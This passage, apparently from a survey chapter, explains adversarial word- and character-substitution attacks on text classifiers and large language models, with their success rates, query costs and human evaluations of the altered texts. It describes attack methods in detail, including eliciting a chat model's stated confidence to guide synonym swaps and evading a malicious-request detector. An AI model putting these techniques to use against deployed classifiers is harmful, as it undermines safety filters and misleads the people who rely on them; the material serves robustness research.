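TextFooler first tries to replace "funny". The candidates from the word embeddings are "comical", "amusing", "humour" and "ludicrous". The second step removes "humour" because it is a noun, and "ludicrous" fails the sentence similarity check. TextFooler then chooses "comical" because it gives the lower classifier confidence, 71% compared with 89% for "amusing".

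For "warm", the program tries "heated", which gives a 41% probability of a positive label, and "lukewarm", which gives 18%. Both flip the label to negative. The program chooses "heated" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original, and the result is "A heated and comical film". The attack took ten queries: one for the original review, five for the deletions (including the stop words) and four for the replacements.

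Most readers would still take this for a favourable review, but "heated" matches the wrong sense of "warm". The embeddings give each word a single vector, so "warm" has the same vector whether it describes a film or a room. Jin and colleagues list a similar mistake by the real program, which replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other".

### TextFooler's results on BERT

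Jin and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers on samples of 1,000 texts. On MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, an attack success rate of about 87%. Their program changed 16.7% of the words, or about three in a 20-word review, and used 166 queries per review.

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
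| One-sentence film reviews (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| News stories (AG News) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

Much of this damage depends on choosing the right places to edit. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words at random positions, accuracy was 68.3% on the one-sentence reviews and 80.8% on the news stories, compared with 11.5% and 12.5% when the program chose the positions. The program still picked the most harmful synonym at each random position. Ordinary variation, such as one reviewer writing "movie" where another writes "film", would lower accuracy less, because people don't choose positions or synonyms for their effect on a classifier.

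The success rate also depends on how strictly the program checks meaning. Without the check on sentence similarity, the model's accuracy on the short reviews fell further, to 6.2%, and the attack needed only 131 queries. In a review that described animated faces as "very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the check was on and with "diction" when it was off. Later human studies found that many of TextFooler's outputs change the meaning even with the check.

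### Searching for combinations of words

TextFooler is greedy, meaning that it does not revisit words it has already replaced. In the invented example, it keeps "comical" even if "amusing" would have worked equally well alongside "heated".

PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) is also greedy but ranks the words differently. A word may matter a great deal to the model and yet have no synonym that does any harm. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, therefore find the most damaging synonym for every word before choosing an order. The score that sets the order is

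H(w) = φ(S(w)) × ΔP(w).

S(w) is the drop in confidence when an "unknown word" symbol replaces w. The softmax φ turns these drops into weights. ΔP(w) is the drop in confidence when the best synonym replaces w.

On IMDB reviews, PWWS cut the accuracy of a convolutional network, an older kind of neural classifier, from 86.55% to 5.50% by changing 3.81% of the words. Replacing words from left to right with the same synonyms cut accuracy to 10.00% but changed 15.06% of the words, so the better order mainly reduced the number of edits. Replacing words with random synonyms until the label changed left accuracy at 45.36% and changed 22.01% of the words.

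The synonyms come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Because most words have several senses, PWWS can choose a synonym for the wrong one. In a review that called a film "funny as hell", it changed "funny" to "laughable", and the classifier switched from positive to negative. PWWS also replaces names with other names of the same type, choosing the most frequent one that never appears in texts with the original's correct label. This can turn a news story about one place into a story about another, which leaves the grammar intact but changes the facts.

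In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) search more widely with a genetic algorithm, which keeps many altered versions of a text and combines them over several generations. Their program starts with 60 versions, each with one word replaced. To make each replacement, it picks a word at random, finds its eight nearest neighbours, and uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the context. It then chooses the one that most raises the attacked model's confidence in the wrong label.

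If no version fools the model, the program builds a new generation. It keeps the best version and creates the others by crossover. For each one, it picks two parents, favouring those that give the model high confidence in the wrong label, and takes each word at random from one parent or the other. It then replaces one more word in each child, a step called mutation. The search stops after 20 generations. One generation can take about 300 queries, since the program scores 60 versions and tries up to four replacement words for nearly all of them.

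If the program replaces the same word repeatedly, the meaning can drift, for example from "film" to "picture" to "image". The version of the attack in Morris and colleagues' software library prevents this by allowing only one change at each position.

The genetic attack succeeded on 97% of texts against a recurrent network that classified IMDB reviews, and it changed 14.7% of the words. A greedy search over the same replacements succeeded on 52%. In one review, the program switched the classifier's label from negative to positive by replacing three uses of "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". The attack succeeded on 70% of the pairs in SNLI, where the hypotheses average nine words and so leave the program fewer words to change.

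*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) changed both the source of synonyms and the search method. Its synonyms come from HowNet, a database that labels more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, or minimal units of meaning. The attack can replace one word with another if a sense of the first has the same sememes as a sense of the second. This gives it more substitutes than WordNet, which has no synonyms for many words, including most proper nouns.

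Zang and colleagues used a search method called particle swarm optimisation, which imitates a flock of birds. The program works on 60 versions of the text for up to 20 rounds and records the best form each version has taken so far. In each round, a version may copy words from its own best form and from the best form found by any version. Early on, it copies mostly from its own best form, so the search covers many combinations. Later, it copies mostly from the group's best form, so the versions become more alike. The program also makes random changes with probability 1 − 2m, where m is the share of words already changed, so these changes stop once half the words differ from the original. The attack fooled a recurrent network on every IMDB review tested.

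### Letting a language model propose the words

A thesaurus offers the same replacements for a word in every sentence, but a masked language model can take the context into account because it learns by predicting hidden words from the words around them. BERT is a masked language model, so an attacker can use one copy of BERT to propose replacements that fool another copy trained as a classifier.

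A replacement word can fit the context and still change the sentence's meaning. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks*, point out that if an attack hides "love" in "I love this movie", BERT may well suggest "hate". They give BERT the original sentence alongside the one with the hidden word, so that its suggestions also depend on the word being replaced.

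*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to suggest replacements for a word without hiding the original. The program passes the whole sentence to BERT once and takes the most probable words at each position as candidates. With "cat" left visible in "I like the cat", BERT is less likely to suggest "dog" than if the word were blanked out. BERT still confuses synonyms with antonyms, so the program filters out antonyms when the task is to classify sentiment. Much as TextFooler does, it ranks words by how far the attacked model's score for the right label drops when each one is hidden.

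Li and colleagues compared their attack with TextFooler and the genetic attack on BERT classifiers:

| Texts | Attack | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (90.9% before) | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| | Genetic attack | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| AG News (94.2% before) | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
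| | Genetic attack | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 |

The genetic attack did far worse here than against the recurrent network, although its IMDB figure comes from only 50 reviews. The attacks also differ in which words they may use, so the table does not show which search method is best.

BAE and CLARE, two other attacks from 2020, also use masked models. BAE hides a word and replaces it with one of the model's suggestions, or inserts a suggested word next to an existing one. CLARE can replace a word, insert one, or merge two words into one, so it can lengthen or shorten the text.

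*WADBERT* (2026) tests TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE on a detector of malicious web requests. The attacks left the detector's accuracy between 63% and 84%. But a high similarity score between the original and altered text does not guarantee that the altered request is still valid or harmful, so a request that gets past the detector may no longer work.

### Misspelling the important words

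Character attacks also begin by ranking the words, then misspell the highest-ranked ones. DeepWordBug swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts letters. A classifier with a fixed vocabulary may treat the misspelled word as unknown, so the edit has much the same effect as deleting the word. A model that splits words into pieces breaks the misspelled word into several fragments, whose embeddings may have little to do with the original meaning.

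TextBugger, published in 2018, tries several changes to each important word and keeps the most damaging one. It can split the word with a space, delete a letter, swap two adjacent letters, substitute a letter that looks similar or is nearby on the keyboard, or replace the word with a similar one. In a comparison by Jin and colleagues, TextBugger succeeded on 86.7% of IMDB reviews against a recurrent network and changed 6.9% of the words, while TextFooler succeeded on 99.7% and changed 5.1%.

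Ren and colleagues object that a spellchecker placed in front of the classifier can easily undo a common misspelling. This is a problem for an attacker, but ordinary writers make such mistakes whether or not a spellchecker is there. Other character edits can leave the text correct. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) includes diacritics among the noise that character attacks add. In Arabic, these marks show short vowels, and writers usually leave them out but may include them for clarity.

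### Changing whole sentences

Word and character attacks alter a sentence but keep its structure. Jia and Liang's 2017 attack on question answering instead leaves the original text unchanged and adds a sentence to the end of the paragraph. To write it, they change some of the question's names, numbers and adjectives, make up an answer of the right type, and combine the two into a statement. Crowd workers then correct the grammar. If the question asks which city hosted a conference in 1998, the added sentence might name the city that hosted a different conference in 1997.

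The new sentence shares many words with the question but does not answer it, so the right answer stays the same. Across 16 published models, the average F1 score, which here measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the right one, fell from 75% to 36%. The models were matching words between the question and the paragraph without checking that the sentence was about the right event. Real documents also contain near matches, so this result is more relevant to ordinary use than results from most word swaps.

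*AdvExpander* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) adds detail inside existing sentences. It uses grammar rules to find phrases that can take a modifier, then searches for modifiers that lower the model's confidence in the right label. One target model classifies pairs of questions by whether they mean the same thing. In a pair about vehicle accessories, the program added the same words, "whom I interviewed", after "most people" in both questions, and the model's answer changed from "paraphrase" to "non-paraphrase".

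Shao and colleagues also attacked two models with certified robustness to word substitution, which means a mathematical proof that no swap from a given list of synonyms can change the model's answer on the texts the proof covers. Their insertions pushed these models' accuracy below chance, as they did for the other models. The proofs still held, but they covered only word swaps, so they gave no protection against an added clause.

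Controlled paraphrase changes the grammar of the entire sentence. In a 2018 system by Iyyer and others, a neural network rewrites a sentence to fit a grammatical template, such as a subordinate clause followed by a main clause. "The film works because the actors are good" might become "Because the actors are good, the film works." As Shao and colleagues note, the network does not search for rewrites that cause errors in a particular model. An attacker instead generates several paraphrases and checks whether any changes the model's answer. Because a single paraphrase isn't chosen to cause an error, the error rate on single paraphrases is closer to measuring the effect of ordinary variation than TextFooler's success rate is.

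Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) looked for rewording rules that change a model's answers to many inputs. Their method translates a text into another language and back to get paraphrases, keeps those that change the model's answer, and generalises the differences into rules. Roth and colleagues give the example of replacing "What" with "Which" before a noun, as in "What colour is the car?" and "Which colour is the car?" People use both forms, so real users could encounter failures under such a rule. A rule also shows a developer what to fix, whereas the change from "mood" to "mooP" applies to one news story.

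### When the attacker sees only the answer

A decision-based attack gets little feedback until the label flips, so many such attacks make large changes first and then undo as many as possible.

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes a method that uses only the model's outputs. The program picks 30% of the positions in a text at random and replaces the words there with random synonyms, one after another, until the label flips. It then tries restoring each original word on its own and records which restorations leave the label wrong and how similar each makes the text to the original. Finally, it restores those words in order of similarity, stopping just before the model would classify the text correctly again.

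In a 20-word review, the program might replace six words before the label flips. Suppose it could restore any one of four of them without correcting the model's answer. It restores three in turn, but restoring the fourth as well would flip the label back, so the adversarial example keeps three changed words. A genetic algorithm then searches for versions even closer to the original that the model still gets wrong.

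Companies that offer language models online often return only text, and repeated queries cost money or run into usage limits. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, recover some of the missing feedback by asking the model how sure it is. Their prompt requests up to 20 guesses at the label and a confidence rating for each, from "Lowest" to "Highest". The program combines these into a score for each label. It then takes up to five words in random order, tries synonyms for each and keeps those that lower the score for the original answer.

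One review said "the film is a refreshingly serious look at young women". Replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" raised the model's score for "negative" from 0.13 to 0.33. Changing "look" to "heed" then raised it to 0.78, which flipped the label to negative. The model's output scores were accurate enough to guide the search, but the resulting phrase, "a blithely serious heed at young women", is barely English.

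*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) similarly uses the model's stated confidence to guide a version of TextFooler and an attack that introduces common typos. These attacks can alter the user's question, the operator's instructions or a worked example in the prompt.

### Attacking a substitute model

An attacker can build adversarial examples on a substitute model, as Guo and colleagues did with GPT-2, and then use them on the target model. This takes fewer queries to the target, but it works only to the extent that both models make the same mistakes.

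Jin and colleagues tested whether texts that TextFooler had altered to fool one model would also fool two others. On IMDB, the other models classified between 74.9% and 90.2% of these texts correctly. The highest figure was for BERT, on examples built against a convolutional network. Those examples hardly affected BERT, whose accuracy on unaltered reviews was about 91%. On SNLI, the other models classified between 49.4% and 67.7% correctly, far below their usual accuracy of 84% or more.

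One possible reason for the difference is that sentence-pair models share shortcuts, such as the link between "nobody" and contradiction that Wallace and colleagues found. A long film review contains many clues, so a synonym that disturbs one classifier may not affect the clues another relies on.

### Word substitution on large language models

The results on BERT date from 2019 and 2020. Studies from 2025 and 2026 applied similar attacks to large language models and obtained success rates from under 10% to nearly 100%.

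The highest success rates come from Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*. They replaced words with WordNet synonyms, could see the model's confidence in each label, and set no limit on the number of changes. Against Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, the attack succeeded on 98% of IMDB reviews, with about 430 queries per success. It changed 7% of the words, or roughly 15 in an average review. It also succeeded on 99% of reviews against DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, and on 70% against DeBERTa, a later variant. Llama 3 is many times larger than DeBERTa, so size alone did not make it harder to fool.

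Attacks use many of their queries to rank the words, since deleting each word in turn from a 215-word review takes 215 queries. Belde and colleagues instead deleted whole sentences first, then ranked only the words in the sentence that mattered most. This cut the average number of queries from 425 to 362 for DistilBERT but did not reduce it for Llama 3.

Formento and colleagues attacked two small open models, Mistral-7B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, without access to their internal probabilities. The attack could change at most five words, and the altered text had to pass a sentence-similarity check.

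| Model | Task | Attack guided by stated confidence | SSPAttack, which sees only the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Film reviews (SST-2) | 19.7% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | News topics (AG News) | 30.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Film reviews (SST-2) | 17.9% | 14.1% |
| Mistral-7B | News topics (AG News) | 38.3% | 20.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 39.3% | 31.0% |

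Attacks succeeded most often on the yes-or-no questions, on which both models scored only about 60% beforehand. Guessing would give about 50%, so many of the correct answers were probably lucky or uncertain, and a small change could easily reverse them. On the film reviews, where both models were right about 90% of the time, fewer than one attack in five worked. Formento and colleagues also had the models choose word swaps to fool themselves, without any search. This succeeded on at most 3.6% of the texts.

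*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a recent model that returns a decision and a probability instead of text. The attacker could see the probabilities. Replacing words with synonyms reversed 9.1% of Jev's correct decisions, paraphrasing a sentence reversed 8.0%, and editing characters reversed 24.1%. Resending an unchanged request produced a wrong answer only 0.17% of the time.

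These rates are low partly because Hu and colleagues removed altered texts whose right answer had changed, as judged by other language models. This excluded 31% of the synonym attacks and 27% of the character attacks. In addition, about two-thirds of the reference answers came from Jev's stable responses over ten runs, so the test favoured decisions that Jev already made consistently.

The attackers found many of the failures only after long searches. Successful character attacks needed a median of 578 queries, and successful synonym attacks needed a median of 109. When Hu and colleagues sent the altered texts to eight open models without searching further, character edits reversed between 6.7% and 12.7% of correct decisions, and synonym substitutions reversed between 3.2% and 10.4%.

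Placed beside the original TextFooler result, the recent figures vary with the attacker's freedom at least as much as with the age of the model:

| Source | Target | What the attacker sees | Main limit on changes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, 2019 | BERT, short film reviews | Confidence | Sentence similarity | 87% |
| Belde and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3, long film reviews | Confidence | WordNet synonyms, any number | 98% |
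| Formento and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3 8B, short film reviews | Answer and stated confidence | Five words, sentence similarity | 20% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | Jev, mixed decisions | Probability | Review of the right answer | 9% |

The table cannot show how much more robust language models have become since BERT, because these studies used different tasks and none of them attacked the largest commercial chat models with word substitutions.

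Hu and colleagues also tested attacks without a search. For a sample of 120 synonym, paraphrase and character attacks, they sent Jev only the first altered version their program proposed. These versions reversed 0.8% of the decisions, or about one in the sample.

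## Do attacked texts keep their meaning and read like human writing?

Most of the success rates so far were measured without asking people to judge the altered texts. When researchers did ask, people found that many of the texts had lost their original meaning. For some, the correct label had changed, so the model's answer was counted as an error even though it was correct.

Morris and colleagues studied two attacks, TextFooler against BERT and the genetic attack against a recurrent network. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and showed each example to ten crowd workers, with the original and altered text side by side and the differences highlighted. The workers rated how far they agreed that the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues set the pass mark at 4, but TextFooler averaged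 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

Earlier studies had often asked people how "similar" the original and attacked texts were. That wording favours the attacks, because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words. In one review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" and left the rest of the sentence unchanged.

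Morris and colleagues also ran the original and altered versions of each text through LanguageTool, a free grammar checker. It found more errors in the altered version for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Across 3,115 examples, "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 cases to 294, and wrong verb forms after words such as "can't", as in "can't compares", rose from 25 to 328. But film reviews are a narrow sample of English. "They does" is normal in some dialects, though no speaker of any dialect would write TextFooler's "they does a ok operating of painting this family".

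In a third test, workers saw one short review at a time and judged whether it was real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They took 43% of the altered reviews for human writing and wrongly flagged 18.6% of the originals as altered.

### What happens under stricter constraints

Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that matched human judgement. Based on surveys about word pairs and whole passages, they required a similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement, and at least 0.98 between the original and altered sentences. They also rejected any swap that made LanguageTool report a new error. The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, uses the same search method as TextFooler.

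| Texts | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| One-sentence film reviews (MR) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

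People also found the new texts harder to spot, with an accuracy of 58.8%. The word threshold caused most of the drop in attack success. Removing it raised success on the one-sentence reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% for removing the sentence threshold and 11.6% for removing the grammar check.

Morris and colleagues list ten randomly chosen reviews with the output of both attacks. TextFooler fooled BERT on nine of them, and TFAdjusted fooled it on one. That one review credited a film with "some clever bits", which TextFooler changed to "some clever smithereens" and TFAdjusted changed to "some clever traits".

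The remaining success rate, between 5% and 15%, probably understates how often a valid adversarial example exists, because thresholds this strict also reject harmless synonyms and the search tries only word swaps. Even so, most of TextFooler's original successes depended on changes that people would not accept.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, judged four word-substitution attacks more harshly. They had people rate individual word swaps, then used probabilities to extend the results to whole texts. They estimated that 96% to 99% of the attacked texts did not keep their meaning. The estimate is this high partly because of the number of swaps. If 60% of swaps were acceptable, independently of one another, only 8% of texts with five swaps would have all five acceptable.

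### Better search or looser constraints

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues did for the genetic attack. The difference could have come from a better search or from looser constraints. According to Morris and colleagues, TextFooler accepted replacements with a similarity to the original word as low as 0.5 (Jin and colleagues give 0.7), while the genetic attack required at least 0.75. To separate the two explanations, Morris and colleagues ran both searches against BERT on the same short reviews under the same constraints.

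| Constraints | TextFooler's search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% (77 queries) | 95.0% (3,226 queries) |
| TFAdjusted's | 10.6% (27 queries) | 12.0% (4,432 queries) |

The genetic search succeeded slightly more often in both rows, so TextFooler's lead had come from its looser constraints. Changing the search moved the success rate by less than four percentage points, while changing the constraints moved it by more than 80. TextFooler's advantage is speed, since the genetic search needed more than 40 times as many queries.

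### Why similarity scores let opposites through

Software learns word embeddings from the contexts in which words appear. "Good" and "bad" appear in nearly the same contexts ("the acting was good", "the acting was bad"), so ordinary embeddings place them close together. TextFooler's embeddings had an extra round of training to correct this.

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) found, using news stories, that this correction works well against antonyms but poorly against other replacements that aren't synonyms. The paper measured how well a similarity threshold separates true synonyms from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The threshold scored 0.98 against antonyms but only 0.63 against synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, such as "urge" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". It scored 0.43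 against other forms of the same word, because "films" is closer to "film" than most real synonyms are. Raising the threshold therefore favours swaps like TFAdjusted's change from "film" to "films" in the Philip Glass example.

The check on whole sentences is weaker, and a simplified case shows why. Suppose a sentence's embedding is the average of its word embeddings, which all have the same length and point in unrelated directions. If an attack replaces one of n words with another whose similarity to it is c, the similarity between the two sentences is

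(n − 1 + c) / n.

TextFooler compares stretches of about 15 words. Replacing one of 15 words with an unrelated word, whose similarity to the original word is 0, gives a score of 0.93. Replacing "good" with "bad" gives 0.97 if the similarity between those two words is 0.6. The score stays high even when the new word changes the meaning, because the other 14 words are the same.

Real sentence encoders are more complex than an average, but they behave much the same way. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in each story and compared the versions using the encoder that TextFooler uses. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even replacing words with random common ones left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or more, while many attacks set their minimum similarity at around 0.85 or lower.

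Attacks that take their candidates from BERT are more exposed to antonyms, unless they add their own filter. Among BERT's top 30 suggestions for a word, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.06 to 0.09 antonyms, or about one for every 11 to 17 words attacked. Even a rare antonym matters, because the search tries many candidates and keeps the most damaging one. When the task is to classify sentiment, that is often the antonym.

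Corrected embeddings also miss some reversals of meaning. TextFooler changed a review that called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable". BERT's classification changed from negative to positive, and a reader might also judge the new version positive.

Chiang and Lee also measured how often PWWS picks a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. Of the 26,600 swaps they examined, 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense. The count is strict because it relies on WordNet and on a program that predicts which sense applies.

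In a test where an average of 4.37 verbs per text were changed to the wrong form, LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors. TFAdjusted's texts may therefore contain new grammatical errors even when LanguageTool finds none.

### Nine attacks compared

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), the largest human study, covers nine word-level attacks on classifiers of film and Yelp reviews. The 378 participants first read original and altered texts one at a time. They labelled each text positive or negative, said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it, and rated its clarity. They then saw other altered texts beside the originals and rated whether each kept the original meaning, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

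| Attack | Participants gave the original label | Participants judged it computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov (greedy word swaps) | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
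| IGA (a later genetic attack) | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| All altered texts | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Originals | 88.78% | 21.43% | |

Readers did little better on BAE and CLARE texts than the 50% they would get by guessing between two labels. Both attacks take their words from a masked language model. TextFooler and the faster genetic attack use the corrected embeddings, and readers gave their texts the original label about as often as they did for unaltered reviews. The difference from unaltered reviews was not statistically significant for those two attacks, or for Kuleshov and IGA.

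TextFooler's 85.9% measures how often the label stayed valid, whereas the poor ratings that Morris and colleagues collected measure how well the text kept its meaning. A review usually contains several clues to its sentiment, so readers can still tell that the writer liked the film after the details have turned to nonsense. Dyrmishi and colleagues' own participants gave TextFooler only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning. At least for sentiment, then, labels stay valid more often than texts keep their meaning. This may not hold for a task such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where a single word can determine the answer.

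The altered words were often easy to find. When participants knew how many words the program had changed, they picked out 52.38% of them. Participants were much more likely to suspect an altered text when its meaning was unclear. They judged 86.8% of the altered texts computer-altered when they found the meaning "not clear", compared with 25.5% when they found it "very clear".

The sample probably makes the attacks look somewhat more noticeable than they usually are. Dyrmishi and colleagues drew texts as evenly as they could from different levels of change, with up to 40% of the words changed, but many attacks usually change far less. People were more suspicious of texts with more altered words, though the amount of change had no clear effect on whether they gave the original label. All the texts were 50 words or shorter.

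### How suspicion depends on the question

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024), in *Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Human*, measured how sure people are that a text has been altered, which a yes-or-no question can't capture. They collected 3,715 ratings of film-review sentences on a scale from 1 (very confident that a person wrote it, with no alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer had altered it). They used three word-level attacks and one, by Pruthi and others, that introduces typing errors.

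| Texts | Average suspicion |
|---|---|
| Originals | 2.05 |
| Genetic attack | 2.23 |
| TextFooler | 2.24 |
| Typing errors (Pruthi) | 2.55 |
| BAE | 2.68 |

These differences are small, and those between the originals and the first two attacks were not statistically significant. If ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicious, raters suspected 27% of the altered texts and 17% of the originals. If every rating above 1 counts, the figures are 71% and 61%. Tonni and colleagues note that the second count is closer to the 60.3% of altered texts suspected in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study. But participants in that study suspected only 21% of the originals.

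The gap between altered and original texts is a better guide than either figure alone. It was about 38 percentage points for Morris and colleagues, 39 for Dyrmishi and colleagues and 10 for Tonni and colleagues. The attacks and questions differed between studies, and individual judgements were unstable. Of 315 sentences rated by three people, only 43 got the same score from all three. When Tonni and colleagues told another group of raters that most of the sentences were altered, the average score for originals rose to 2.42, compared with 2.64 for altered texts.

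Automatic measures of overlap and similarity hardly predicted these ratings. The strongest correlation was −0.14, where 0 means no relationship. Tonni and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict suspicion directly and made TextFooler reject candidates with high predicted scores. People picked the new version as the more human one in 18 of 23 pairs of texts.

*Double Perturbation* (2021), which swaps synonyms in sentences that a program may already have altered slightly, also produces text closer to ordinary writing. On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated the naturalness of the altered sentences at 3.63 and the originals at 3.87. But a synonym swap left people's judgement of sentiment unchanged for only 85% of the original sentences and 71% of the altered ones.

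### What survives human filtering

Some attacked texts pass a demanding human check. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used 14 attack methods to build AdvGLUE, a benchmark covering five tasks, which they describe in *Adversarial GLUE*. For the main automatic attacks, they kept an example only if it fooled all three models used for the search. They also dropped word-level examples in which more than 15% of the words had changed. Five trained crowd workers then labelled each remaining example, and at least four had to choose its original label for it to be kept.

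The filtering cut TextFooler's success rate from 95.4% to 9.0% on short film reviews and from 61.5% to 1.6% on MNLI. After filtering, no attack had a success rate above 11% on any task.

Wang and colleagues say that around 90% of the examples change the meaning or mislead people, but their own breakdown does not support so high a figure. Automatic filters removed 60–80% of the examples before anyone read them, and a text that fails to fool a second model may still be valid. Of the examples that people read, 30–40% failed because the workers disagreed and another 20–30% because the label had changed, so people accepted between 30% and 50%.

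The accepted examples also lowered the scores of models that were not used to find them. ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, averaged 93.2 on the ordinary versions of the tasks and 41.7 on AdvGLUE. DeBERTa fell from 92.7 to 60.9. The benchmark also includes examples written by people and added distractions, such as random web addresses. Selection favoured texts that fool several models, so these scores cannot be used to estimate how often such texts arise.

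Misspellings survived the filtering better than synonyms did. In Wang and colleagues' tests on MNLI, TextBugger's success rate after filtering was 8.9%, more than five times TextFooler's. Readers can repair a broken word such as "hu ge" more easily than a wrong synonym. One method, which rewrote sentences by fixed rules meant to preserve the meaning, fooled the models on 0.3% to 6.6% of the inputs, depending on the task, even before filtering.

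### Writing new text instead of swapping words

An attack can avoid awkward substitutions by generating a whole new text. *NaturalAdversaries* (Gabriel, Palangi and Choi, 2022) first identifies the words that most influence a classifier's answers. GPT-2 then writes a text from those words and the opposite label. The words come from an existing text, but the new text is not a rewording of it, so people have to decide its correct label.

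The attack has a black-box version, which estimates each word's influence from the classifier's outputs, and a white-box version, which uses gradients. Gabriel and colleagues compared both with TextFooler and a word-level HotFlip, using 150 texts from each.

| Task | Attack | Judged natural | Fooled the target | Fooled another classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | TextFooler | 53% | 69% | 59% |
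| | HotFlip | 27% | 30% | 55% |
| | NaturalAdversaries, black-box | 67% | 30% | 55% |
| | NaturalAdversaries, white-box | 73% | 21% | 36% |
| Sentence pairs | TextFooler | 57% | 57% | 46% |
| | HotFlip | 64% | 33% | 38% |
| | NaturalAdversaries, black-box | 73% | 31% | 43% |
| | NaturalAdversaries, white-box | 89% | 27% | 42% |

The new texts were more natural but fooled the target much less often. The drop in success was much smaller against a classifier that had not been used to create the texts. On sentence pairs, TextFooler's lead in success rate over the white-box version shrank from 30 percentage points to four.

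The hate-speech figures depend on a generous rule that labelled a text toxic if any one of three workers thought it was. One generated text welcomed a vaccine's popularity but questioned whether it was good for democracy. It was labelled toxic, so the classifier's failure to flag it counted as an error. Gabriel and colleagues still found the texts somewhat useful for training. Training a hate-speech classifier on 150 of the white-box examples raised its F1 on a separate test from 55.0 to 56.7, compared with 55.6 for TextFooler's examples.

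Texts altered by more recent word-swapping attacks still score low on fluency. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate texts altered by several decision-based attacks limited to very few queries. On short film reviews, the new attack scored highest for fluency, at 38%, and the older ones scored between 28% and 34%. On news stories, three of the older attacks scored between 10% and 14%. A language model's ratings are only a substitute for human ones, but these are consistent with the earlier studies.

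*Q-FAKER* (2025) instead has a language model generate the adversarial text without querying the target. Human raters scored the texts from 1 to 5 for meaning and naturalness, and found that the method preserved the meaning and made the texts more natural.

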